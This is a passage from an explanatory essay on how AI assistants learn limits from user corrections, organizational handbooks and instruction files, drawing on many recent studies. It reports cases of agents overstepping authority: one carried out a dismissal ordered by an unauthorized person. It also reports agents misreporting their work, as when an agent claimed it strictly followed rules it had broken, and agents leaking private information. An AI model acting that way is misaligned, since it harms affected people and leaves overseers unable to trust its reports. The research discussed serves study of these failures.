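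The first comparison used a shopper who reacted plainly to the result, and four or five runs per judge.

| Who decided what the model learned | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The models that judged their own work reached averages of 55 and 45 by day 7, then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp tested the self-judging method with user comments for a year in five new runs, which ended at an average of 5. A run that learned from the true outcome finished the year at 61.

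Kongsilp also built a separate judge, a small model that received the user's request and reaction but not the agent's work, and that did not change during a run. Its second version scored reactions from a more lifelike shopper, who sometimes gave up politely. In one case the shopper asked for men's loafers, the agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction the top score. In three of the five runs, the agent learned from one to three such episodes on the first night, and its scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

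So few examples could do this because the model took in at most six lessons on its first night, and one failure could be a large part of its training. The skill was also narrow. In a successful run, the model learned almost nothing except to finish a purchase instead of browsing until its steps ran out, and a lesson in which the agent bought nothing taught it the opposite.

The third version of the judge first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, then whether it was favourable. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Kongsilp's labelling guide was written after the earlier failure was seen, though, and included an almost identical example. Four of the five runs with this version scored 53 to 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60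 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the runs that used the true outcome. Kongsilp does not settle what caused the decline.

Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 means that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since every run started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

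An assistant that keeps Ruth's corrections as notes can delete a bad one, and real users may be less polite than the simulated shopper. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of its 250,000 conversations and polite in 5.6%. Larger models may also be more robust, but they don't necessarily recognise polite dissatisfaction better. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled Kongsilp's training data classified about half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval, even though it had written them itself.

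Complaints are a better guide. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise answers that real users had criticized. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the criticism and 70% when it didn't. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The size of the gain is uncertain because another model judged whether the problem was fixed, and on this material it agreed only weakly with a human check. Criticism also helped when the researchers planted errors in good answers and so knew what was wrong. An assistant that needs more evidence to believe "great, thanks" than to believe "no" will less often wrongly conclude that a user has given permission, but it will ask some needless questions.

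### When the user cannot see the result

Sincere approval is also uninformative if the user doesn't know what happened. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the agent changes bookings and orders in a database but the customer sees only the conversation. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, then thanked it and left, although it had not completed the task.

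The judge correctly identified these customers as satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it accepted for training were failures. After 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter models solved had fallen from 23% to 4%. The thanks did not cause all of that drop, because models that learned from the true outcome also fell, from 23% to 13%. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where learning from the true outcome raised the score from 28% to 35% and learning from customers' reactions lowered it from 25% to 2%.

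Ruth also couldn't see that her assistant had put her passport number in a hotel form. Even sincere thanks for the booking wouldn't have shown whether she minded sharing the number. The assistant could have learned more from her reaction by telling her what it shared: "I booked the room and gave the hotel your name, phone number and passport number." If she then approved or objected, she would be judging the disclosure as well as the room.

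### Users who have not formed a view

Ruth may also have no answer even when she sees everything. If the assistant asks whether a shop may store a "payment token", she might say yes just to get on with the purchase.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models users who are still forming their preferences, using a model called CoPref ("co-constructed preferences"). A product has a set of features *F*, and at turn *t* of a conversation the user has formed preferences about only a subset, *S*ₜ. The subset grows when the assistant mentions another feature in a way that lets the user form a view of it. Which kind of mention does this depends on the feature, and the model sorts features into three categories borrowed from economics.

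| Kind of feature | What lets the user form a view | Shopping example | A comparable limit for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price | How much the assistant may spend |
| Experience | Examples | A style she knows when she sees it | How blunt a letter in her name may be |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Whether a shop may keep her card details |

Saracay and colleagues checked these categories with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. Those who asked for examples could then state a preference 85% of the time, and those who asked for an explanation 75% of the time. Only gender fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't use a fixed list of what to explain. The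 researchers counted any written preference as success and did not test whether people would give the same one a week later.

The researchers then built CoShop, a benchmark with 300 simulated users shopping for clothes, films or books. Each user has one target item. The agent has five turns of conversation. It searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one based on the preferences they have formed so far. The pair succeeds only if that item is the target.

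Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to help the user form them. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with users who could answer any question and 27.7% with CoPref users. None of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three domains, or brought out more than 54% of the users' preferences. The models asked many questions but rarely explained a technical feature, and when they showed examples, they tended to repeat what the user already knew. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already said. When the researchers replaced one model's item descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. All five models are now several versions old, and newer ones may explain more.

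Some preferences form only when the user learns something new. *AcCoRD* (2026) calls these "triggered" preferences and notes that direct questions can't elicit them. For example, Ruth has no view on payment tokens until the assistant tells her that the shop could charge her card again without asking. Only the answer she gives after that explanation is worth storing, since she said yes earlier without having a view.

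### Is there a fixed boundary to learn?

CoPref still assumes that the right answer exists before the user knows it, because each simulated user has a target item from the start and a preference never changes once it has formed. Every mistake bound makes a similar assumption, that some rule in the class is the true one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that such assumptions are often false. Sixty years of research on surveys and decisions has found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and form preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If Ruth forms her limit only when the assistant asks about it, a different question would have produced a different limit, and no number of corrections is enough for the assistant to learn it.

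In ratings that developers use to train language models, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and zero to a differently worded request for the same thing. These are extreme cases, but on pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the raters also judged content to be 13 points less harmful on average, so adding more raters would not cancel out the effect of the inconsistency.

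One reply to the objection is that some limits are firm before anyone asks. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about who should get a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their larger study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on choices where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% on controversial ones. Broader values may last longer still. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* cites research that found people's values in life typically change only over years.

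People also seem to repeat a yes or no more consistently than a number. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer when asked again whether they would choose to be tested, but only 14 of 42 named the same amount they would pay. The first result is less impressive because almost everybody wanted the test both times. Even yes-or-no answers are less consistent when people are close to indifferent. Participants in *Ambiguity preferences for health* repeated such choices 76% of the time.

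None of these studies tested a ban as personal as Ruth's on writing to her brother-in-law. Answers were steadiest on questions where most people agree, and her ban might be just as steady or might change with recent family events. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preferences are real, and list signs of one: it stays the same over time and under different wording, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what the person does. The assistant can easily check the first two. It could ask Ruth about her passport number when she sets the rule, then ask a differently worded question about a visa form a week later. If the answers match, it can store a ban. If they don't, it should store "ask first" and show her the actual form the next time it asks.

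The assistant should expect Ruth's spending cap to be a range. If she says $80 one month and $90 the next, asking her for an exact figure is wasted effort. The assistant only needs to ask about a purchase when its price falls between the two.

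## Vague standards and rare situations

If Ruth has only a rough sense of what is too much, she could tell her assistant to follow that sense instead of giving it a number. Suppose she exempts hotel rooms on work trips from her $80 cap. She can say "never spend over $200" or "spend what is reasonable". The $200 limit is a rule, with a fixed test that everyone will apply the same way. "Reasonable" is a standard, which takes judgment to apply. A $230 room may be reasonable during a trade fair, and a $150 room may be unreasonable when the hotel next door charges $90.

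The law uses both rules and standards. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) contrasts a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, which is a rule, with a grocery store's duty to clean up spills, which is a standard. The store must take reasonable care under the circumstances, but it has no fixed deadline, such as three minutes, for cleaning up.

### When a rule is worth writing

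Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two by cost. A rule usually costs more to create because the lawmaker has to work out in advance what it should require. A standard costs more to apply because people must interpret it whenever they decide how to act, and a court must interpret it again when it judges what they did. The extra cost of a rule is incurred once, while the extra cost of a standard recurs with each use. If a rule costs *R* more to write and a standard costs *s* more at each use, the rule is cheaper after *R*/*s* uses.

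Kaplow wrote about law, and applying the argument to an assistant requires an analogy that Kaplow did not draw. Ruth acts as the lawmaker when she states a limit and as the court when she corrects a breach, and the assistant is the person who has to decide how to act. If Ruth needs 30 minutes to draw up a table of hotel prices by city and season, and two minutes to review each booking under "reasonable", she recovers the time spent on the table after 15 bookings. If she travels twice a year, that takes more than seven years.

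The analogy is weaker for interpretation, because a citizen may need a lawyer to find out what a standard requires, while a language model can interpret "reasonable" in seconds. The main drawbacks of a standard are therefore the model's errors and the time Ruth spends on them.

Kaplow's point about timing applies better here. People can follow a rule more closely when they can easily find out what it requires before they act, whereas a standard gets its content only afterward. Ruth's assistant can check a price against $200 before it books, but it learns what she considers reasonable only when she objects, which is too late if the room is non-refundable.

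### How far one correction carries

Suppose the assistant books a $230 room in Geneva, and Ruth says that was unreasonable. Her objection would rule out every higher price in every city if her limit were a fixed cap, but under a standard it settles only that booking, and the assistant has to decide which other bookings are like it.

At that price, six circumstances might matter: whether the city is expensive, whether a trade fair is on, whether a client is paying, whether cheaper rooms are available nearby, whether Ruth arrives late and whether she has to work in the room. Together they make 64 kinds of booking.

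| What the assistant knows about Ruth's judgment | Most errors at this price |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it treats every kind of booking separately | 64 |
| Two of the six circumstances matter, but not which two | 7 |
| Only the client and the cheaper rooms matter | 4 |

The middle figure comes from halving. There are 15 ways to choose two circumstances and 16 possible sets of verdicts for each pair, so there are at most 240 rules.

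An assistant with the wrong idea of similarity does worse than any of these. If it sorts bookings by city and trade fair while Ruth sorts them by client and alternatives, its rule class doesn't contain her rule, so it will keep making errors.

Nobody can list in advance all the circumstances a real standard must cover. Ruth would want "reasonable" to cover a rail strike or a broken ankle even if she had never thought of either. A few corrections from her can teach the standard only if the assistant already groups situations roughly as she does. Plaut and colleagues' safety guarantees depended on a similar assumption, that an answer about one situation is a safe guide to others close to it.

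### What language models already know

Language models may have much of this sense of similarity before their first correction, because they learn from a lot of text in which people call things rude, fair or excessive. If so, Ruth only has to teach the assistant where she differs from other people.

Models are very good at predicting what people think on average. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 Americans' ratings, from 0 to 9, of how appropriate 37 behaviours were in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differed from the mean rating by 0.68 points on average, less than any participant's ratings did. Three later models each came closer than at least 98% of participants. The comparison favours the models, because they were estimating the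 average while the participants were giving their own opinions.

The models also tended to err in the same direction. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people had in mind reading hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. Ruth might therefore have to make the same correction whichever company's model she uses.

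*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, with models in place of the people. Over nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced even patterns that contradict legal textbooks. In judging negligence, for example, the models, like people, gave more weight to what others usually do than to costs and benefits. But they were better at identifying what matters to people than at judging how much it matters. In the hotel example, the assistant might know from the start which circumstances to consider and need corrections mainly to learn how much extra each one justifies.

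Patel and colleagues also found that models were weak at judging reasonable amounts. They asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the reasonable amount of 25 things, and compared the answers with those of about 250 people. The models' answers broadly followed people's but varied much less. For example, almost every model answer gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord owes a tenant before entering for repairs. On some questions, the typical model answer was also far from the typical human one. When asked how long the government could reasonably detain an immigrant before removal, the median human answer was 10 days and the median model answer was 90.

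Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a standard as a rule. But their questions gave almost no circumstances, so the models may still adjust their answers when the facts change. Ruth's assistant may interpret "reasonable" as a default figure that she never chose and doesn't know about.

Tact at work is harder for models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 2,262 personal and workplace dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Ten people also chose between the actions in each dilemma. Where at least 80% of them agreed, some of the strongest models still recommended the other action in 15% to 20% of cases. In one dilemma, a manager was as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team. Nine in ten people advised hiding the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it.

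When people were evenly divided on a dilemma, a model that answered it 20 times gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average. About half of users would disagree with that advice, and because it rarely varies, they can't tell from it that opinion is split. The researchers told the models to commit to one action, so an assistant allowed to ask the user questions might do better.

### The average person and Ruth

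A model can predict the average person's judgment well and still predict one person's judgment poorly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes had 677 people rate how private various texts were, including medical questions and e-mails. Agreement among them was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The larger models' ratings closely matched the average, but they matched an individual's ratings only about as well as two individuals' ratings matched each other.

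Telling the model about the user helps, though not always. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 307 short statements of privacy preferences and thousands of decisions about what phone apps may access. A statement could contain rules, such as sharing location only for navigation, or standards, such as allowing access when the benefit is clear and immediate. Without the statements, a model matched the majority's decision in up to 86% of tasks, but its agreement with some individuals was as low as 27%. Adding a user's statement raised agreement for some users, to as much as 100%, and lowered it for others.

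Some of the disagreement came from users' hasty choices. When participants reviewed cases where the model had decided differently from them, they preferred its decision 49% of the time. A user who objects to how the model applied a vague standard may therefore change her mind after hearing its reasons, which seldom happens with a fixed rule such as a $200 limit.

A standard can also change meaning when the model changes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that different models may behave differently after training on the same written principles, because they interpret vague wording differently. If the developer replaces the model behind Ruth's assistant, the new model may interpret "reasonable" differently, even though "$200" will mean the same as before.

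For a user with ordinary views, the model's prior knowledge probably replaces most of the corrections that a standard would otherwise need. The number still needed depends on how unusual the user is. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) likewise argues that general norms alone are not enough for an agent that makes privacy decisions for one person.

### Knowing a norm and breaking it

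The access-compliance gap, in which agents break rules they have in front of them, also applies to norms that models learned in training. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found that the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, differed clearly between appropriate and inappropriate disclosures, but its replies followed the norm in only 57.5% of 200 scenarios.

Larger agents also disclose too much. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents using contextual integrity, a theory that judges a disclosure by whether it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, an agent might have to send a colleague the names of the office supplies on a shopping list that also contained personal items. In 117 such scenarios, the agents disclosed something they should have withheld 67.9% of the time on average. The rate was 13.7% for Claude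 Opus 4.7 and 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the best at including the information the task required.

Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other models fail, so these rates don't show how often agents leak in everyday use. Three simple countermeasures reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points in the tasks that agents attempted. In conversations that Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated for *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, characters played by models shared private information with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who were not entitled to it.

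As with stored corrections, a check before each message leaves would help more than another reminder from Ruth.

### Waiting for a rare limit

An assistant needs more corrections to learn a limit that is vague. If the limit applies only in rare situations, the assistant will usually do more tasks before the first correction. Suppose a situation arises at random in one task in 500, and a single correction would teach the assistant what to do. The situation first arises after 500 tasks on average, which is 20 months at 300 tasks a year. The chance that it doesn't arise in the first 500 tasks is 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 37%.

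A long clean record is therefore weak evidence that the assistant knows the limit. Suppose Ruth would notice any breach, and at first she thinks her assistant is equally likely to always respect the limit or always break it.

| Tasks without a breach | Chance that the situation has not arisen | Chance that the assistant would break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 45% |
| 500 | 37% | 27% |
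| 1,000 | 14% | 12% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 5% |

For a limit that comes up in every tenth task, 50 clean tasks would bring the last figure below 1%.

Situations that are each rare can be common as a group. If Ruth has 20 unrelated limits of this kind, one of them comes up about every 25 tasks. After 500 tasks, she should expect seven of the 20 not to have come up yet. The last one takes about 1,800 tasks, or six years, to appear.

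Stating a rare limit in advance takes one sentence. If Ruth doesn't state it, there is a 45% chance that the situation will arise within a year and that an assistant that doesn't know the limit will break it. Stating the limit is worth her time unless the error would be trivial, but she has to think of the situation first. The assistant can help with that, because the same situation would arise about 600 times a year among 1,000 users with 300 tasks each. A developer could therefore have the assistant ask new users about it at the start.

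Ruth can handle a rare event with a short rule, "If this happens, stop and ask me." It is quick to write, has a fairly clear test and leaves the judgment until she knows the facts. She would have to answer one question in 500 tasks. Kaplow's argument seems to count against writing a rule for a rare event, since a detailed one may never be worth the effort, but Ruth doesn't need a detailed rule.

### A colleague's medical letter

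Suppose Ruth's assistant is tidying a shared folder at her office and finds a hospital letter about her colleague Daniel's treatment. Ruth has banned the assistant from giving out her own health details, but the ban doesn't cover anyone else's. What the assistant should do depends on how the letter got into the folder.

| How the letter got there | What Ruth would want |
|---|---|
| The office scanner misfiled it | Tell Daniel and nobody else |
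| Daniel shared it so that Ruth could arrange cover | Use the dates and ignore the rest |
| Daniel left it for the personnel department | Leave it alone |
| Daniel misplaced it, and his appointment is tomorrow | Tell Daniel immediately |

The recipient also matters. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that a detail that is fine to share with a close friend can be risky to share with a manager.

If such letters turn up once in 500 tasks and the four cases are equally likely, the assistant will need about 4,200 tasks on average to see all four, which would take 14 years at Ruth's rate. It might make only four errors in that time, but each could reveal Daniel's illness to someone at work, and Ruth's correction could not undo that.

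The assistant will probably recognize that the letter is private. Models in Meisenbacher and colleagues' study tended to rate texts as more private than people did. The greater danger is that when Ruth asks for a summary of the folder, the assistant will include the letter because it is there. Goel and Gurevych tested this kind of failure, in which an agent responds to a loosely worded request by passing on everything it can see.

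Ruth could prevent most of this by saying, "If you find someone else's medical papers, don't copy, summarize or forward them. Tell me there's a personal document, and whose it is, and ask what to do." The wording matters because even a message to Ruth that names the clinic would disclose something about Daniel. The rule is slightly too broad, since it would also make the assistant ask about a letter Daniel shared with Ruth on purpose, but that would happen only about once in 2,000 tasks.

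Ruth's answer may not settle the matter either, because the letter is about Daniel and her employer may have its own duties. *Position* (2025), a critique of privacy tests for language models, points out that norms can differ from what people prefer. For example, patients may object to doctors having to report certain diseases, but the reports protect public health.

The rule also doesn't mention payslips or divorce papers. The assistant has to judge whether these are similar enough to a medical letter, and its general knowledge of what people consider private helps. If it is too cautious, Ruth has to answer an unnecessary question.

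## The limits of an organization

Ruth alone decides what her assistant may buy for her, but her employer also has a say in what happens to Daniel's medical letter. Suppose the firm's 50 employees share one assistant. A staff handbook sets some of the assistant's limits. Any employee can correct the assistant, and some employees can overrule others. The handbook tells staff to book travel two weeks ahead, but everyone books a few days ahead and nobody objects.

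### Sharing the corrections

If a rule takes 20 corrections to learn and the assistant applies each one for everybody, the 50 employees send an average of 0.4 corrections each. With 50 separate assistants, the firm would need 1,000 corrections for the same rule. A shared assistant also encounters rare cases sooner. At 300 tasks a year, Ruth waits 20 months on average for a situation that arises in one task in 500, but 50 people with the same workload encounter it about every 12 days.

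A shared memory spreads misunderstandings as widely as correct lessons. If one employee says "never e-mail a price list" and means only her own clients, the assistant may stop sending price lists for the other 49 employees.

Pooling also assumes that employees would give the same answers. Suppose 40 of them would let the assistant send a draft contract to a client and ten would not. A single rule can match at most 80% of their judgments on draft contracts, however many corrections arrive, because the corrections conflict. The halving algorithm would soon have no rules left. But this limit applies only to the disputed cases. If draft contracts make up 5% of the work and everyone agrees about the rest, one rule can still match 99% of all judgments.

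The assistant can get past the ceiling if it can tell the two groups apart. If the ten are the legal team, it can learn one rule for them and another for everyone else. At 20 corrections per rule, members of the legal team send an average of two corrections each, and the others send an average of half a correction each. If the ten have nothing in common, the assistant has to remember them by name.

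### How far trained reviewers agree

People who apply the same written policy still disagree, as content moderators do when they decide whether posts break a website's rules. Researchers usually measure moderators' agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

For *BAN-PL* (2023), three trained moderators from the Polish site Wykop.pl judged 134 posts from a collection of harmful content, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.59. If half of their verdicts would have matched by chance, two moderators agreed on about 80% of posts. If each moderator also had the same independent chance of departing from the usual verdict on every post, even a rule that always gave the usual verdict would match a single moderator only about 88% of the time. The moderators might have agreed more in their normal work, where they can see the conversation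 around a post.

A written policy reduces disagreement. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had censored. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.37 when they used their personal opinions and 0.52 when they applied Facebook's written standards, so the standards reduced disagreement by roughly a quarter.

Kappa can make agreement look worse than it is when violations are rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators' average kappa for identifying scams was only 0.25, although they gave the same answer more than 97% of the time. Trained staff can also be very consistent on clear violations. For *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers rechecked 500 comments that professional raters had labelled. They doubted at most 2% of the violations the raters had found, but thought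 8% of the comments the raters had passed might break a rule.

Ruth's firm should therefore expect some contradictory corrections even if everyone has read the handbook, and it needs a way to settle them. Wykop.pl has five moderators vote on each reported post and sends appeals to moderators who did not vote on the post. On Reddit, according to *The Gray Area* (2026), experienced moderators often correct the decisions of less experienced ones.

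### Who may set a limit, and who may lift it

A vote can settle a dispute between equals, but the 50 employees can't vote to ignore the law. Their limits come in layers.

| Layer | Example | For whom it holds | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Keep tax records for a fixed number of years | Everyone | The legislature |
| Company policy | Get the finance manager's written approval for payments over $2,000 | All 50 employees | The finance manager |
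| Team habit | Send clients nothing after 6 p.m. | Ruth's team | The team's manager |
| Personal wish | Show Ruth each draft before sending it | Ruth | Ruth |

An action is allowed only if every layer allows it. So Ruth can forbid the assistant to write to a client for her even if the firm permits it, but she can't approve a payment that company policy forbids. The assistant can accept "don't" from any employee about that person's own work. When someone says "go ahead", it has to check that they control the layer that set the limit. Duties are harder to combine than bans. If policy requires an answer to every complaint within two days, but Ruth has to check the draft and is away, the assistant will break one of the two rules whatever it does.

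The assistant should record who gave each correction, whom it applies to, and who may undo it. With a single user, the only question is where the correction applies, and that is mostly a matter of which situations it covers rather than which people.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) express the problem mathematically in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. The agent chooses the action that maximizes a weighted sum of its users' interests, under two hard constraints. It may not grant a request that conflicts with one from someone with more authority, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorizes. Without the first constraint, 49 employees who want quick payments could outweigh one finance manager who wants control over payments.

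The researchers tested 26 models on simpler versions of the problem. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to developing new models, while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. Even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on.

### A manager contradicts the handbook

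Suppose a supplier's invoice for $3,000 arrives, and the assistant holds it for the finance manager's approval. Martin, who manages Ruth's team, objects: "Don't sit on invoices. Pay them the day they come in."

Martin decides how quickly his team's work gets done, but he has no authority over payment approvals. His correction holds for his own team, and he or his superiors can withdraw it. Only the finance manager can lift the approval rule. The assistant should therefore follow the part of the correction that Martin controls and pay his team's invoices of up to $2,000 on the day they arrive. For the $3,000 invoice, it should ask the finance manager for approval the same day and tell Martin why the payment is waiting. If the finance manager says that Martin may approve up to $5,000 himself, the assistant should store this as an exception to the policy, under the finance manager's name.

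If the assistant ignored Martin, he would have to repeat himself whenever it was slow to pay a small invoice. If it stored his words as a rule for the whole firm, and the firm received ten invoices a month above $2,000, the assistant would make 30 unapproved payments before a quarterly audit. The suppliers and Martin would be pleased, so nobody who saw the payments would be likely to object.

Agents do make this mistake. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a handbook that allowed only two named people to authorize a dismissal. The inbox contained an order from a third person, a vice-president, to dismiss an employee immediately. In every run the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal, revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure. In one run, it looked for written authorization from the two named people, found none and still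 went ahead.

In another of their tasks, the agent was right to follow an e-mail over the handbook, because the handbook's author had sent it and the user had said it took precedence. An agent can tell these two cases apart only by checking the sender's authority.

Models may instead go by the order in which they read their instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions on small matters such as how to name a field. When two conflicting lines appeared in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. By a keyword count, at most 3% of replies in two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict, so Martin might never learn that he had contradicted a policy. Even when explicit labels marked just two levels of priority, every model obeyed the labels in less than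 95% of its replies. A large firm may have many more levels. The usual systems allow for fewer than five, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test with up to twelve in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*.

### How reliably agents follow a written policy

τ-bench and its successors, including τ²-bench, which simulates a customer-service desk, are the best-known tests of how well agents follow a company's rules. They mainly check whether the company's database ends up in the right state, which is an imperfect measure of compliance. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, because the right response in some tasks is to refuse.

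An agent can also break rules while reaching the right result. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a perfect score on τ²-bench, and found a breach of procedure in 48. Many breaches were minor, such as writing to the customer and using a tool in the same step. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found violations in only 11 of 341 successful airline runs, because a forbidden change to the database usually makes the task fail. With a different model, it found violations in 17 of 98 successful runs. Checking the outcome therefore catches many forbidden actions but misses skipped steps, such as failing to ask for approval.

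Larger organizations have too many rules to fit on a few pages. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) simulates a bank with 698 documents that the agent must search. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports that the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks this way. When the agent received the necessary documents at the start, the best result was still only 39.7%, so finding the right rule was only part of the difficulty. Newer models may do better.

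Panavas and colleagues' benchmark has 65 office tasks with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. They changed names, thresholds and procedures for each task so that an agent couldn't rely on a version it had seen before. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, and tasks have 12.7 requirements on average. The best model passed 36.2% of attempts in July 2026. In newer scores, published alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 52.3%. If the requirements were independent, an agent would reach that score by meeting each one about 95% of the time.

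In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by reporting that it had followed the handbook. In one, a laboratory result was a day too old for an insurance request. The agent sent the request without opening the result, then reported that it had strictly followed the rules. Employees who rely on such reports will miss errors they would otherwise have corrected.

Agents also struggle when several policies apply to one request. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested nine models in 30 simulated companies and found errors in 33.1% of such cases. Sometimes the agent can't see a fact the policy depends on, such as which clients have signed a confidentiality agreement. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), every model broke the policy in at least 54 of 60 risky cases of this kind. Corrections would help little in these cases, because the agent needs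 access to the missing records.

### Instruction files in software projects

Open-source software projects are organizations whose rules anyone can read. Many now keep instructions for coding agents in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found at least one of these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects. The median set of instructions had 818 words. On average, about half of the statements were rules, most often about code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. Zarzycki found no stated reason for 74% of the directives, so an agent has to guess which situations each one covers.

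Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, collected 823 written policies from 12 projects and found that only 12 of those policies had a close match in another project. For example, Django requires an issue number in the message that describes a change, while Flask forbids one. An assistant that has learned one organization's limits may therefore have to learn another's from scratch.

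Instruction files change what agents do. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The files raised costs by about 20% but didn't significantly change the share of tasks that agents completed.

Compliance varies greatly from rule to rule. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 instructions against changes that agents had made to real projects. Agents always followed 54% of the instructions and never followed 37%. The evidence for each instruction was thin, with a median of three relevant changes, and about three in ten of the sampled automatic checks did not test the instruction properly. But even among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were followed either always or never. A firm that finds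 perfect compliance with a few rules has therefore learned little about the rest.

Agents often don't look for the rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on tasks from projects that restrict contributions written by AI. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Each agent that broke a rule then received one correction, which named the clause and asked for a fix.

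| What the project required | Compliance before the correction | Compliance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 55% to 97% |
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 90% to 100% |
| Contribute nothing written by AI | 0% | 0% to 23% |
| Leave a critical step to a person | 0% | 0% to 33% |

The ranges cover the four agents, and the last row is based on only nine or ten runs per agent. One correction usually made an agent add a step but rarely made it withdraw work its user had requested. An organization should therefore enforce its bans outside the model where it can. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system that turned instruction files into external checks and reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% for the same rules in the prompt.

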